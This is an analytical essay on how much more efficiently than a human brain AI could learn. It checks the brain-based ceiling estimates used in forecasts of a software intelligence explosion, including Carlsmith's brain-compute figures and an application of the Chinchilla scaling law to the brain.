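# How much more efficiently than a human brain could AI learn? Building and checking the estimates used in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

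## The claim that AI can learn more efficiently than a brain

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of computer chips stays fixed and every gain comes from software. Software here means everything that improves AI other than more computing power: algorithms, training data, training methods and the tools that developers build around a finished model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for such an explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They coined the term ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research, and their forecasts start from the moment a company deploys it.

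Such a process has to stop somewhere, because for any given amount of computation there is some best possible software. No program, for example, will ever make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. Forecasters call the point where software can't be improved any further the effective limits, and nobody knows where it lies. The best-known attempt to estimate it uses the human brain as a reference point. It relies on the claims that a person becomes an expert with far less computation than an AI system needs, and that the brain's own way of learning is far from the best possible.

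### The basic terms

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. Multiplying gains together means adding their OOMs. Developers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The notation 1e24 means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Training efficiency is the capability a developer gets per unit of training computation. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date.

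Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP. A year later, the developer can use 4.5 times as much computation, and better algorithms reach the same capability with a third of the computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives roughly these yearly rates for the years preceding it. The second training run uses 4.5e25 FLOP, but the better algorithms triple its effective compute to 1.35e26. That is 13.5 times the first run's effective compute, a little over one order of magnitude more. If the hardware had stayed the same, effective compute would only have tripled, a gain of about half an order of magnitude.

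### Why a forecast needs a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after a company deploys ASARA. They define it, for concreteness, as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking at 30 times human speed. Their simulation follows successive doublings of software, where one doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. The time that each doubling takes depends on the one before:

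next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the research labour working in parallel doubles. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are r = 1.2 and p = 0.3. They also assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that ASARA makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes about 3.4 per cent less time than the one before, so the formula produces infinitely many doublings in about 11 months. This is an artefact of the equation, so Davidson and Houlden impose a ceiling on software. After each doubling they subtract a constant from r, chosen so that r reaches zero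 when software reaches the ceiling.

The ceiling therefore matters long before AI gets near it. Progress starts to slow once r drops below 1, and if r starts at 1.2, that happens after a sixth of the doublings between ASARA and the ceiling. If the ceiling is twice as far away, progress accelerates for twice as many doublings. Using their own range for the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. When a reader questioned the upper end of one part of that range, Davidson raised it by 6 OOMs and reran the simulation. The chance of compressing three years hardly changed, but the chance of compressing ten rose by roughly ten percentage points. A rough estimate of the ceiling is enough to judge whether progress would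 speed up noticeably, but the probability of an extreme explosion depends heavily on where the ceiling is.

### The two steps and the seven factors

Davidson and Houlden build their ceiling in two steps. They first estimate how much less efficiently ASARA would learn than a human. They put human lifetime learning, the computation a brain performs over about 30 years, at roughly 1e24 FLOP, and assume that a developer trains ASARA with 1e28 FLOP. They also assume that the trained ASARA does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. On those assumptions, ASARA needs 10,000 times as much computation to learn what the human learned, a gap of 4 OOMs. Because both FLOP figures are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen this to 2 to 6 OOMs.

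The second step estimates the gap between human learning and the effective limits, for which they have no training run to compare with. They list seven ways a learner could outdo a brain, give each a low and a high multiplier, and multiply across all seven.

| Factor | The claim behind it | Range | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | A lifetime supplies far too little data for a learner the size of a brain | 10 to 100,000X | 1 to 5 |
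| Relevance of data | Experts spent only a small part of their lives on focused study of their field | 3 to 10X | 0.5 to 1 |
| Data quality | Even the relevant material could be much better organised and presented | 3 to 300X | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints on the brain | Slow signals and purely local changes to connections rule out methods that a computer can use | 3 to 100X | 0.5 to 2 |
| Variation between humans | People differ widely in ability, and more of the same kinds of difference could carry an AI past the best of them | 3 to 10X | 0.5 to 1 |
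| Fundamental algorithm improvements | Evolution searches blindly and may have missed better ways of learning | 3 to 30X | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | People work together through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal states | 3 to 10X | 0.5 to 1 |

The low values multiply to about 7,000, or just under 4 OOMs. The high values multiply to about 14 OOMs, which the paper cuts to 10. Human learning would then be 4 to 10 OOMs below the effective limits. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs from the first step puts ASARA 6 to 16 OOMs below those limits.

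The paper converts this distance into 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute for AI training had been growing by about 10X, or one OOM, a year when it was written. That rate includes hardware growth, which a software explosion by definition excludes. If software accounted for half of recent progress, as the paper assumes, the same distance equals 12 to 32 years of software improvement at the recent pace.

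Most of the spread in the second step comes from a few rows of the table. At the high end, undertraining alone contributes 5 of the 14 OOMs, and the three data-related factors together contribute 8.5. At the low end, six of the seven factors have the same value, 3X, which looks more like a convention for "some gain, size unknown" than six separate measurements.

Davidson and Houlden write that the second step "involves a fair amount of guesswork" and call it "a massive remaining uncertainty". In the comments under the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader asked why the factor for fundamental improvements ran from 3 to 30X and not to 300X or three million, given that known physical limits barely constrain it. Davidson agreed that this factor was "especially ungrounded". He had added it to cover every improvement the other factors left out,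 after a reviewer pointed out that there could be some. He said he had made the whole list by interviewing people about ways of beating the brain's efficiency, asking them to guess the size of each gain, and having others review the results. He thought a reader could see roughly where the numbers for undertraining, relevance of data and variation between humans came from. He accepted that a much wider overall range would be fair, and guessed that a week of research and expert interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

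He also defended the exercise by arguing that the interviews might have turned up no important way to improve on the brain, but in fact turned up several. This is a reasonable argument for placing the ceiling somewhere above human learning. It is much weaker support for the figure of 4 to 10 OOMs, because people who can name a plausible improvement may still have no idea whether it would increase efficiency by a factor of three or three thousand.

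### Where the estimate came from

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sorted an AI's possible advantages over human minds into separate categories before the Forethought work did. It asked what an AI would gain by reinvesting its intelligence in itself, and considered the returns on brain size, speed and population separately. Yudkowsky observed that humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms, while an AI could do the equivalent. He mainly wanted to know whether such reinvestment would sustain itself, which is closer to asking whether r exceeds 1 than to asking where progress stops. He doubted that anyone yet knew enough about the space of possible algorithms to calculate precisely, and proposed writing down explicit curves that historical evidence could contradict.

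The Forethought figure first appeared in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note dated 14 February 2025. The three tried to bound three feedback loops: AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that builds more chips. For software, they imagined a future GPT-6 trained with 1e29 FLOP, 5 OOMs more than a human lifetime of learning. They added 4 to 12 OOMs for improvements on the brain, a range they took from a forthcoming paper by Davidson. The total was 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of about 13. Software therefore contributed more than better chips, which added about 6 OOMs, or more chips, which added about 5 as long as the energy came from the Earth.

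MacAskill and Moorhouse drew on the note to argue more broadly that society should prepare for a century's worth of technological change within a decade. They wrote that large language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, based on the same comparison between GPT-6 and a human lifetime. They also wrote that the upper limit on learning efficiency is probably far above the brain's, citing the note, the brain's shortage of data and the restricted range of algorithms it can run. In their faster scenario, algorithms improve a billionfold over ten years, which is possible only if that limit is far away. They cautioned that progress may run into diminishing returns well before the limit, and that someone with no idea where progress will level off can use the limit only as a guide to how many doublings to expect.

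Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 paper supplied the itemised list. The middle of their range is 11 OOMs, which is 2 OOMs lower than in the February note. Half of that drop comes from assuming a training run ten times smaller for the first fully automated researcher, and the other half comes from lowering the top end of the second step. None of this reflects new measurements of brains or AI systems. The three publications share authors and a basic comparison, so they present one estimate at successive stages of revision.

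### How to build or judge such an estimate

The estimator starts with the baseline, because every later number is a multiple of it. This means deciding how much computation a human lifetime of learning involves, and what an AI must be able to do before it counts as having learned the same thing. For each factor, the estimator then asks what supports the number, which may be an experiment, an analogy with today's AI systems or a guess, and how wide a range that support allows. The estimator also has to check that the factor increases learning per unit of computation. Coordination may not, since a team of AIs that communicates well may achieve more without any member having learned more efficiently.

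An estimate based only on the brain's weaknesses will exaggerate how much more efficiently AI could learn, so the estimator has to reduce it to account for whatever human learners still do better. The estimator can then combine the factors, taking care not to count the same gain twice. For example, choosing more relevant material and choosing better material are hard to separate. Finally, the estimator compares the total with the rate at which researchers have seen training efficiency improve.

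## Choosing the baseline and the unit of measurement

Davidson and Houlden arrive at a baseline of 1e24 FLOP by assuming that a human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second and that an expert learns for 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds. The baseline leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. Almost all of the uncertainty in the lifetime figure comes from the brain's rate of computation, since counting 20 years instead of 30 would lower the result by less than 0.2 OOMs.

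### How much computation a brain does

The rate comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can.

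Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, and sets out the arithmetic in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). A brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. He thinks the same amount of computation plausibly covers the changes in the brain that make up learning, partly because many of them happen slowly, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. That uncertainty matters more here than it did for his question, because the baseline is supposed to measure learning.

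The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work a computer can roughly imitate. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 1e9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP per second to keep up. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith has to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the network would need to be as good as a person. He calls these guesses "very made-up". Estimates from the retina have a similar weakness, because the whole brain could count as anything from a thousand to a million retinas, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

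| Method | Basis | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals crossing synapses, at 1 to 100 FLOP each | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional (retina, older estimate) | Computation needed to detect edges and motion | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional (retina, newer models) | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | An image-recognition network | 1e13 to 3e17 |
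| Limit | The most FLOP that the brain's 20 watts could power, given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | Up to about 7e21 |
| Communication | Signal traffic in the brain compared with that in supercomputers | 1e16 to 3e17 |

Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 1e15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 1e21. He is estimating how much computation would be enough, not how many operations the brain performs or the smallest budget that would work. The 1e24 FLOP figure is therefore best read as an amount of computation that would probably be enough to reproduce a lifetime of brain activity. Because Carlsmith finds the arguments for smaller budgets more convincing than those for larger ones, the figure is somewhat more likely to be too high than too low. If it is too high, people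 learn even more efficiently than the baseline implies.

### From ASARA to human learning

The gap of 4 OOMs comes from dividing 1e28 FLOP for ASARA by 1e24 FLOP for a human lifetime, so any error in the brain estimate changes the gap by the same factor. If the brain actually performs 1e17 FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 1e26 FLOP and the gap shrinks to 2 OOMs. If it performs 1e13 FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 1e22 FLOP and the gap grows to 6 OOMs.

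Carlsmith's mechanistic range therefore accounts for all of Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6 OOMs, which includes no allowance for uncertainty about ASARA's training. If the training figure could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the extremes would be 1 and 7 OOMs, although both errors would have to be large and push the estimate in the same direction.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing rate matters much less to the second step, from human learning to the effective limits. Suppose that only a tenth of what an expert took in over 30 years was relevant to the job. Removing the rest would save up to a factor of ten whether the brain runs at 1e13 or 1e17 FLOP per second, because the rate appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Even a large error in Carlsmith's number therefore matters little when estimating how much more efficiently than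 a brain AI could learn, but it does affect a forecast that starts from ASARA, which also includes the first step. Adding the first step's central estimate of 4 OOMs to the second step's 4 to 10 puts ASARA 8 to 14 OOMs below the limits. If the brain runs at 1e17, the second step stays the same and the total falls to 6 to 12.

The total stays the same if the estimator changes only what counts as human learning. Counting only the relevant tenth of a lifetime lowers the baseline to 1e23 FLOP and widens the first gap to 5 OOMs. The estimator then has to drop the factor of ten for irrelevant material from the second step to avoid counting the same gain twice.

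### Checking the assumptions about ASARA

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, was that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5e26 FLOP. The leading closed models of 2026 have no published estimates, and some of them may have used more. The assumed run of 1e28 FLOP would be 20 times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate developers would reach 1e28 FLOP around the middle of 2027. We can't infer from this trend whether a run of that size would produce ASARA. If a developer produced ASARA with 1e27 FLOP, the gap to human learning would be 3 OOMs instead of 4.

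When developers reveal too little about a language model, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred its training computation from its benchmark scores. These estimates can help show which models are large, but they cannot be used to measure training efficiency, because they already depend on an assumption about how much capability a given amount of computation produces.

The other assumption, that a trained ASARA matches a human expert per FLOP, is needed because the comparison covers only the computation used in training. If ASARA needed 100 times as much computation as a brain to do an hour of the same work, the human would need less computation both to train and to run, and 4 OOMs would understate the human advantage.

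Figures for training runs show that this assumption is linked to the first one, although they can't test it directly. Davidson and Houlden chose it to fit their definition of ASARA. A company that can do 1e21 FLOP per second would finish a 1e28 FLOP training run in about four months. The same chips could then run a million AI workers at 1e15 FLOP per second each, roughly enough to replace each of 1,000 researchers with 30 copies thinking 30 times as fast. If the company had only enough chips to train a model of Grok 4's size in four months, it could run 50,000 such workers, enough to replace about 55 researchers in the same way. To replace all 1,000, its AI would have to be about 20 times as useful per FLOP as a human brain.

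The same dependence appears if the brain uses more computation than Carlsmith's central figure. At 1e17 FLOP per second, the larger company's chips would match only 10,000 brains. To still meet the definition, an AI would have to be 100 times as useful per FLOP as a person. The gap in training computation would shrink to 2 OOMs, and ASARA's advantage once trained would offset part of that. An estimator who changes one of these numbers should check whether the others still apply to the same AI.

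### Upward and downward gains

Saying that new software is 100 times more efficient can mean two things. Suppose the old software reaches a certain capability with a certain amount of computation. The upward gain is the factor by which the old software's computation would have to grow to match what the new software achieves with the original amount. The downward gain is the old software's original computation divided by the amount the new software needs to reach the same capability.

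A made-up scale shows when the upward and downward gains agree. On this scale, the old software scores one point for every OOM of computation above some starting level, so a run 4 OOMs above that level scores 4. If new software adds 2 points at every amount of computation, the same run scores 6. The old software would need 100 times as much computation to score 6, so the upward gain is 100X. The new software can score 4 with a hundredth of the computation, so the downward gain is also 100X. If the new software instead earns 1.5 points per OOM, the run still scores 6 and the upward gain is still 100X. But scoring 4 now takes about 2.7 OOMs of computation, so the downward gain is only about 22X. The two gains are equal only if the curves relating computation to capability are the same number of OOMs of computation apart at the lower score as at the higher one.

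Real curves don't always do this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, with the older LSTM by measuring how much computation each needed to reach a given prediction error. At a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a harder one, 29 times as much. When a gap widens with scale like this, the upward gain from any starting point is larger than the downward gain. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter extended the same curves to 1e23 FLOP and got a gain of more than 20,000X, but warned that this meant extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. A single multiplier for a change in software is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

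Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, separates the two gains even more sharply. The newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger BERT with 3 per cent of its training computation. That is a downward gain of more than 30X for nearly the same performance. But distillation doesn't let a developer surpass the best model already trained with the same budget, so there is no corresponding upward gain. The 3 per cent also leaves out the computation used to train BERT. An estimator can leave this out, just as the baseline for a human student leaves out the teachers' education, but has to treat both sides the same way.

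Davidson and Houlden treat their 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning as upward gains because downward gains have a limit. Nobody could train a generally capable AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single fragment of text. Applying their high value downward is nearly as implausible. Ten OOMs below 1e24 FLOP is 1e14 FLOP, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second at the assumed rate, so a learner would have to acquire an expert's knowledge in that time.

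The upward reading avoids the floor, but it gives 10 OOMs a clear meaning only if human-style learning keeps improving along a very long scaling curve. Getting 10 OOMs more from a lifetime's computation means matching what human-style learning would achieve with 1e34 FLOP, the equivalent of ten billion lifetimes. No one has observed any learner at that scale, and the largest known AI training run is more than 7 OOMs short of it. If human-style learning stopped improving well before then, an AI that surpassed its highest level would have no finite upward gain, because no amount of extra computation would let human-style learning catch up.

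The seven factors also mix the two kinds of gain. Davidson and Houlden derive most of the factor for undertraining by working out how much less computation could match a brain's performance, which is a downward gain. They base the factor for variation between humans on making a learner more capable, which is an upward gain. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a downward gain is worth the same as an upward gain of the same size.

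Historical evidence has a similar limitation, because the past gains that Davidson and Houlden cite were measured at a fixed level of capability. When a commenter on their LessWrong post pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened their case against very large upward gains. He knew of no data on upward gains but suggested how to get some. Researchers could train the best model they can today with only as much computation as GPT-3 used, then work out from the scaling curves of GPT-3's time how much computation the same result would have taken then.

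### Learning per operation

The estimate should include a factor only if it increases how much a learner learns from each operation. Computers can also differ from brains in how many operations they do per second, per joule or per dollar. These hardware differences matter a lot for building AI, but the estimate should exclude them.

Speed is the easiest to separate. An AI that ran 30 times as fast as a brain could get through 30 years of learning in one, but would still use 1e24 FLOP if it learned in the same way. Energy can be more confusing because its room for improvement is also several OOMs. In the same comments, Davidson worked out that a brain doing 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets about 5e13 FLOP per joule, a little better than today's chips. The minimum energy for erasing bits would allow roughly 3e19 FLOP per joule, almost 6 OOMs more. Davidson and colleagues rightly counted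 such gains under chip technology in their February 2025 note, since adding them to a ceiling for software would mix two different quantities.

Falling prices cause the same problem. The reader who questioned the upper limit pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. This is a fair reply to the claim that no technology could improve so much, but it isn't evidence that a learner could learn 8 OOMs more from each operation.

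Carlsmith stresses that counting FLOP also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves. He gives the example of the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse in a brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at each time step. With more memory, the same simulation would have needed fewer operations, but the simulated brain would not have learned any more. An estimator should therefore assume the same ample memory on both sides of the comparison before attributing a reduction in FLOP to a better way of learning.

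Some of the brain's handicaps only partly pass the test. Faster signals alone would raise the number of operations per second. They would count as a gain in learning efficiency only if they allowed a learning method that slow signals rule out, and only to the extent that this method got more from each operation. Sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, can also improve while training efficiency gets worse. A learner that went over each example a thousand times instead of once might need a tenth as many examples, but it would do about 100 times as much computation.

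## Training for longer than a human lifetime

The largest factor on Davidson and Houlden's list is undertraining, which they put at 10 to 100,000X. A learner is undertrained if it has so little data for its size that a smaller learner with more data would do as well with less computation. They argue that the human brain is undertrained because it has an enormous number of connections and only one lifetime to adjust them. An AI system has no lifespan, so a developer can train a smaller network on far more data. The upper end of their range comes from a formula that researchers fitted to language models.

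### The Chinchilla scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each parameter, processing a token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less text.

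Until 2022, developers mostly chose large models. Earlier research had advised anyone with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at the AI company DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that size and data should grow at the same rate. One of their three methods was to fit the final losses to a formula of the form E + A/N^a + B/D^b, which gave:

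loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because no model can predict text perfectly. The N term is the loss from limited model size, and the D term is the loss from limited data. Their sum is the reducible loss.

A compute budget is best used when a 1 per cent increase in model size would help as much as a 1 per cent increase in data, which happens when aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found a ratio of about 20, estimating that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on about 20 billion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion.

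DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. DeepMind used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60 per cent. Gopher had about a twentieth of the recommended data per parameter. The formula implies that a model with the recommended ratio could have matched Gopher's loss with between a quarter and a half of the computation, a saving of 2 to 4X, depending on which published constants one uses.

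### Applying the law to a brain

Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and assume that the brain takes in one data point per second, or about 1e9 in 30 years. At 20 data points per parameter, a learner with 1e14 parameters would need 2e15 data points, which would take more than 60 million years to take in at one per second.

Davidson and Houlden first read the possible saving off a chart that extended the Chinchilla results to the brain, and got over 5 OOMs. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI then wrote code to calculate it properly and got 4.5 OOMs. The saving is a downward gain. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 1 to 5 OOMs, acknowledging that the best proportions of size to training data might be completely different for a brain.

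The published constants are enough to check the result, though the figures below are new calculations that Hoffmann and colleagues do not report. With 1e14 parameters and 1e9 data points, the brain has a size term of only 0.007 and a data term of 1.24, so its reducible loss is about 1.25, almost all from a shortage of data. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute splits it more evenly, with about 0.56 from limited size and 0.68 from limited data. It has about 2.5e8 parameters and takes about 1.3e19 FLOP to train on about 8e9 tokens. By the same 6ND rule, the brain's lifetime of learning takes 6e23 FLOP, which is 4.7 OOMs more.

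Taken literally, this means a model with 250 million parameters has learned as much as a human brain. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, six times as many, and its text often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. So the law can't apply to brains. Its constants come from one kind of network predicting one kind of text, and nobody has measured a brain's loss on the same scale.

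The formula also implies that a brain with a thousandth as many synapses and the same experience would see its reducible loss rise only from 1.25 to 1.31. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should have favoured much smaller brains if the extra synapses contributed so little. Either large brains learn far more from limited experience than the formula implies, or many synapses do something other than store what a person learns.

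### Testing the law outside its range

The brain is far outside the range of the experiments. It has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and a fifth as much data as their smallest training set. Its ratio of data to parameters is even further outside the range, at one data point for every 100,000 parameters.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the original runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted one agreed with the 20 that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

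None of this changes the result for the brain much. The original constants before rounding give 4.5 OOMs, the same as Besiroglu's earlier calculation, and the refitted constants give 4.7. Another fit to the same data, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), gives 4.9. This agreement offers limited reassurance because every version uses the same mathematical form and the same experiments.

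The formula fits worst when there is little data per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than models trained with similar compute and the formula could not fit them well. The brain's ratio of data to parameters is 40,000 times lower than 0.4.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a more systematic problem with the Chinchilla formula. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. But when the researchers trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, extra data helped the larger models more. Both findings suggest that the formula may underestimate how much a shortage of data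 hurts a large learner, which would make the brain more undertrained than the calculation implies.

Such errors usually grow as a formula is extrapolated further. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller of the original runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examined 24 published sets of experiments and found that at least 13 did not cover a wide enough range of tokens-per-parameter ratios to support extrapolation.

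The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies between learners. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 on newer collections of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and found that they should read 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule recommends for the same computation. With computation fixed, a model that reads more data must be proportionally smaller, so the ratio rises by a factor of about 5 to 45. Since changing the training task can shift the ratio this much, the best ratio for a brain is highly uncertain.

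### What counts as a data point

The estimate depends far more on the assumed rate of one data point per second than on the constants. Ordinary speech supplies about three tokens per second. Vision could supply many more, because a typical image-recognition model cuts a picture into about 200 patches and processes each one like a token. Carlsmith's figure for visual recognition was ten pictures per second, which would be about 2,000 data points per second from vision alone.

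A raw count like this is too high because most of what a person sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that two text collections with equal numbers of tokens can differ in duplication, difficulty and coverage. A second of experience may teach more than one token does if it is spent in conversation, or less if it is spent looking at a wall. Nobody knows how to convert a lifetime of experience into the kind of tokens the formula was fitted to.

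The table shows how the gains change with the number of data points per second, keeping the brain's computation at the baseline of 1e24 FLOP and its synapses at 1e14. The upward gain here is how many times longer the brain would have to learn before it matched the best model a developer could train with 1e24 FLOP. All gains are in OOMs, calculated from the published constants.

| Data points per second | Data points in 30 years | Downward gain, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Downward gain, refitted constants | Upward gain, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants |
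|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1e10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1e11 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1e12 | None | None | None |

Each tenfold increase in the data rate reduces the downward gain by about 2 OOMs. At 1,000 data points per second, even the best-proportioned language model would need about 3e24 FLOP to match the brain, so the brain would be the more efficient learner.

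The calculation has to hold computation at 1e24 FLOP because the 6ND rule would otherwise raise it along with the data. At 1,000 data points per second, the rule implies that a brain performs 6e17 FLOP per second, which is 600 times Carlsmith's central figure. Accepting that number would also mean raising the baseline. With computation fixed, each synapse does only a hundredth of an operation per data point at that rate. This is plausible, since most neurons are silent at any moment, and some AI models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. If the estimator counts only as many synapses as 1e24 FLOP could keep active, the downward gain rises from 1.3 to 1.5 OOMs at 100 data points per second and becomes 0.2 OOMs at 1,000.

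It is also unclear what in the brain corresponds to a parameter. Describing a synapse may take several numbers, such as its strength and how fast it recovers after a signal, and many synapses may hardly change with experience. But this uncertainty matters little when computation is held fixed. Counting only 1e12 trainable connections instead of 1e14 changes the downward gain by less than 0.1 OOMs, because the shortage of data causes nearly all of the loss either way.

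### Getting more out of limited data

The Chinchilla experiments trained models on less than one full pass through their text, while people encounter the same words, faces and problems thousands of times. If repeated material were as useful as new material, a learner with little data could make up for the shortage by reusing what it had.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far this works. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With ordinary methods, repeating the text too often or making the model too large eventually increased the loss, because the models memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times the usual strength, prevented this. The loss then kept falling as the models grew, even when they had 140 times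 as many parameters per token as Chinchilla's rule recommends.

The improvement soon levelled off. Kim and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 3.43 on this text. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit to 3.27, and using larger models in the group lowered it further. The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also found that adding models to a group like this kept lowering the loss.

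These results support the part of the argument about brains that says making a learner larger helps less and less when data is fixed, until nearly all the extra computation is wasted. They also show that the Chinchilla formula doesn't determine how much a learner can get from its data. If a brain's methods made each data point worth five times as much as ordinary training does, that would have the same effect as raising the rate from one data point per second to about five. The downward gain would then fall from 4.9 to 3.6 OOMs.

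The experiments stop far short of the brain's ratio of parameters to data. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters per token, while the brain has 100,000 per data point. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested similarly sized models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that getting the most from repeated data can take too many sequential training steps for any developer with a deadline.

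All of these methods improve sample efficiency by using more computation. For instance, Xu and colleagues' technique trains the model on a second copy of each text with some words hidden. This helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data, but it increases the computation for every training step, so training efficiency may not improve.

### Whether AI can get enough data

Developers already train many models well past the Chinchilla optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), Meta's Llama-2-7B read 2 trillion tokens and Google's Gemma 2-9B read 8 trillion, which works out to about 290 and 890 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues put current ratios as high as 2,000. The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and developers accept a worse ratio because a small model is cheaper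 to run once trained (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

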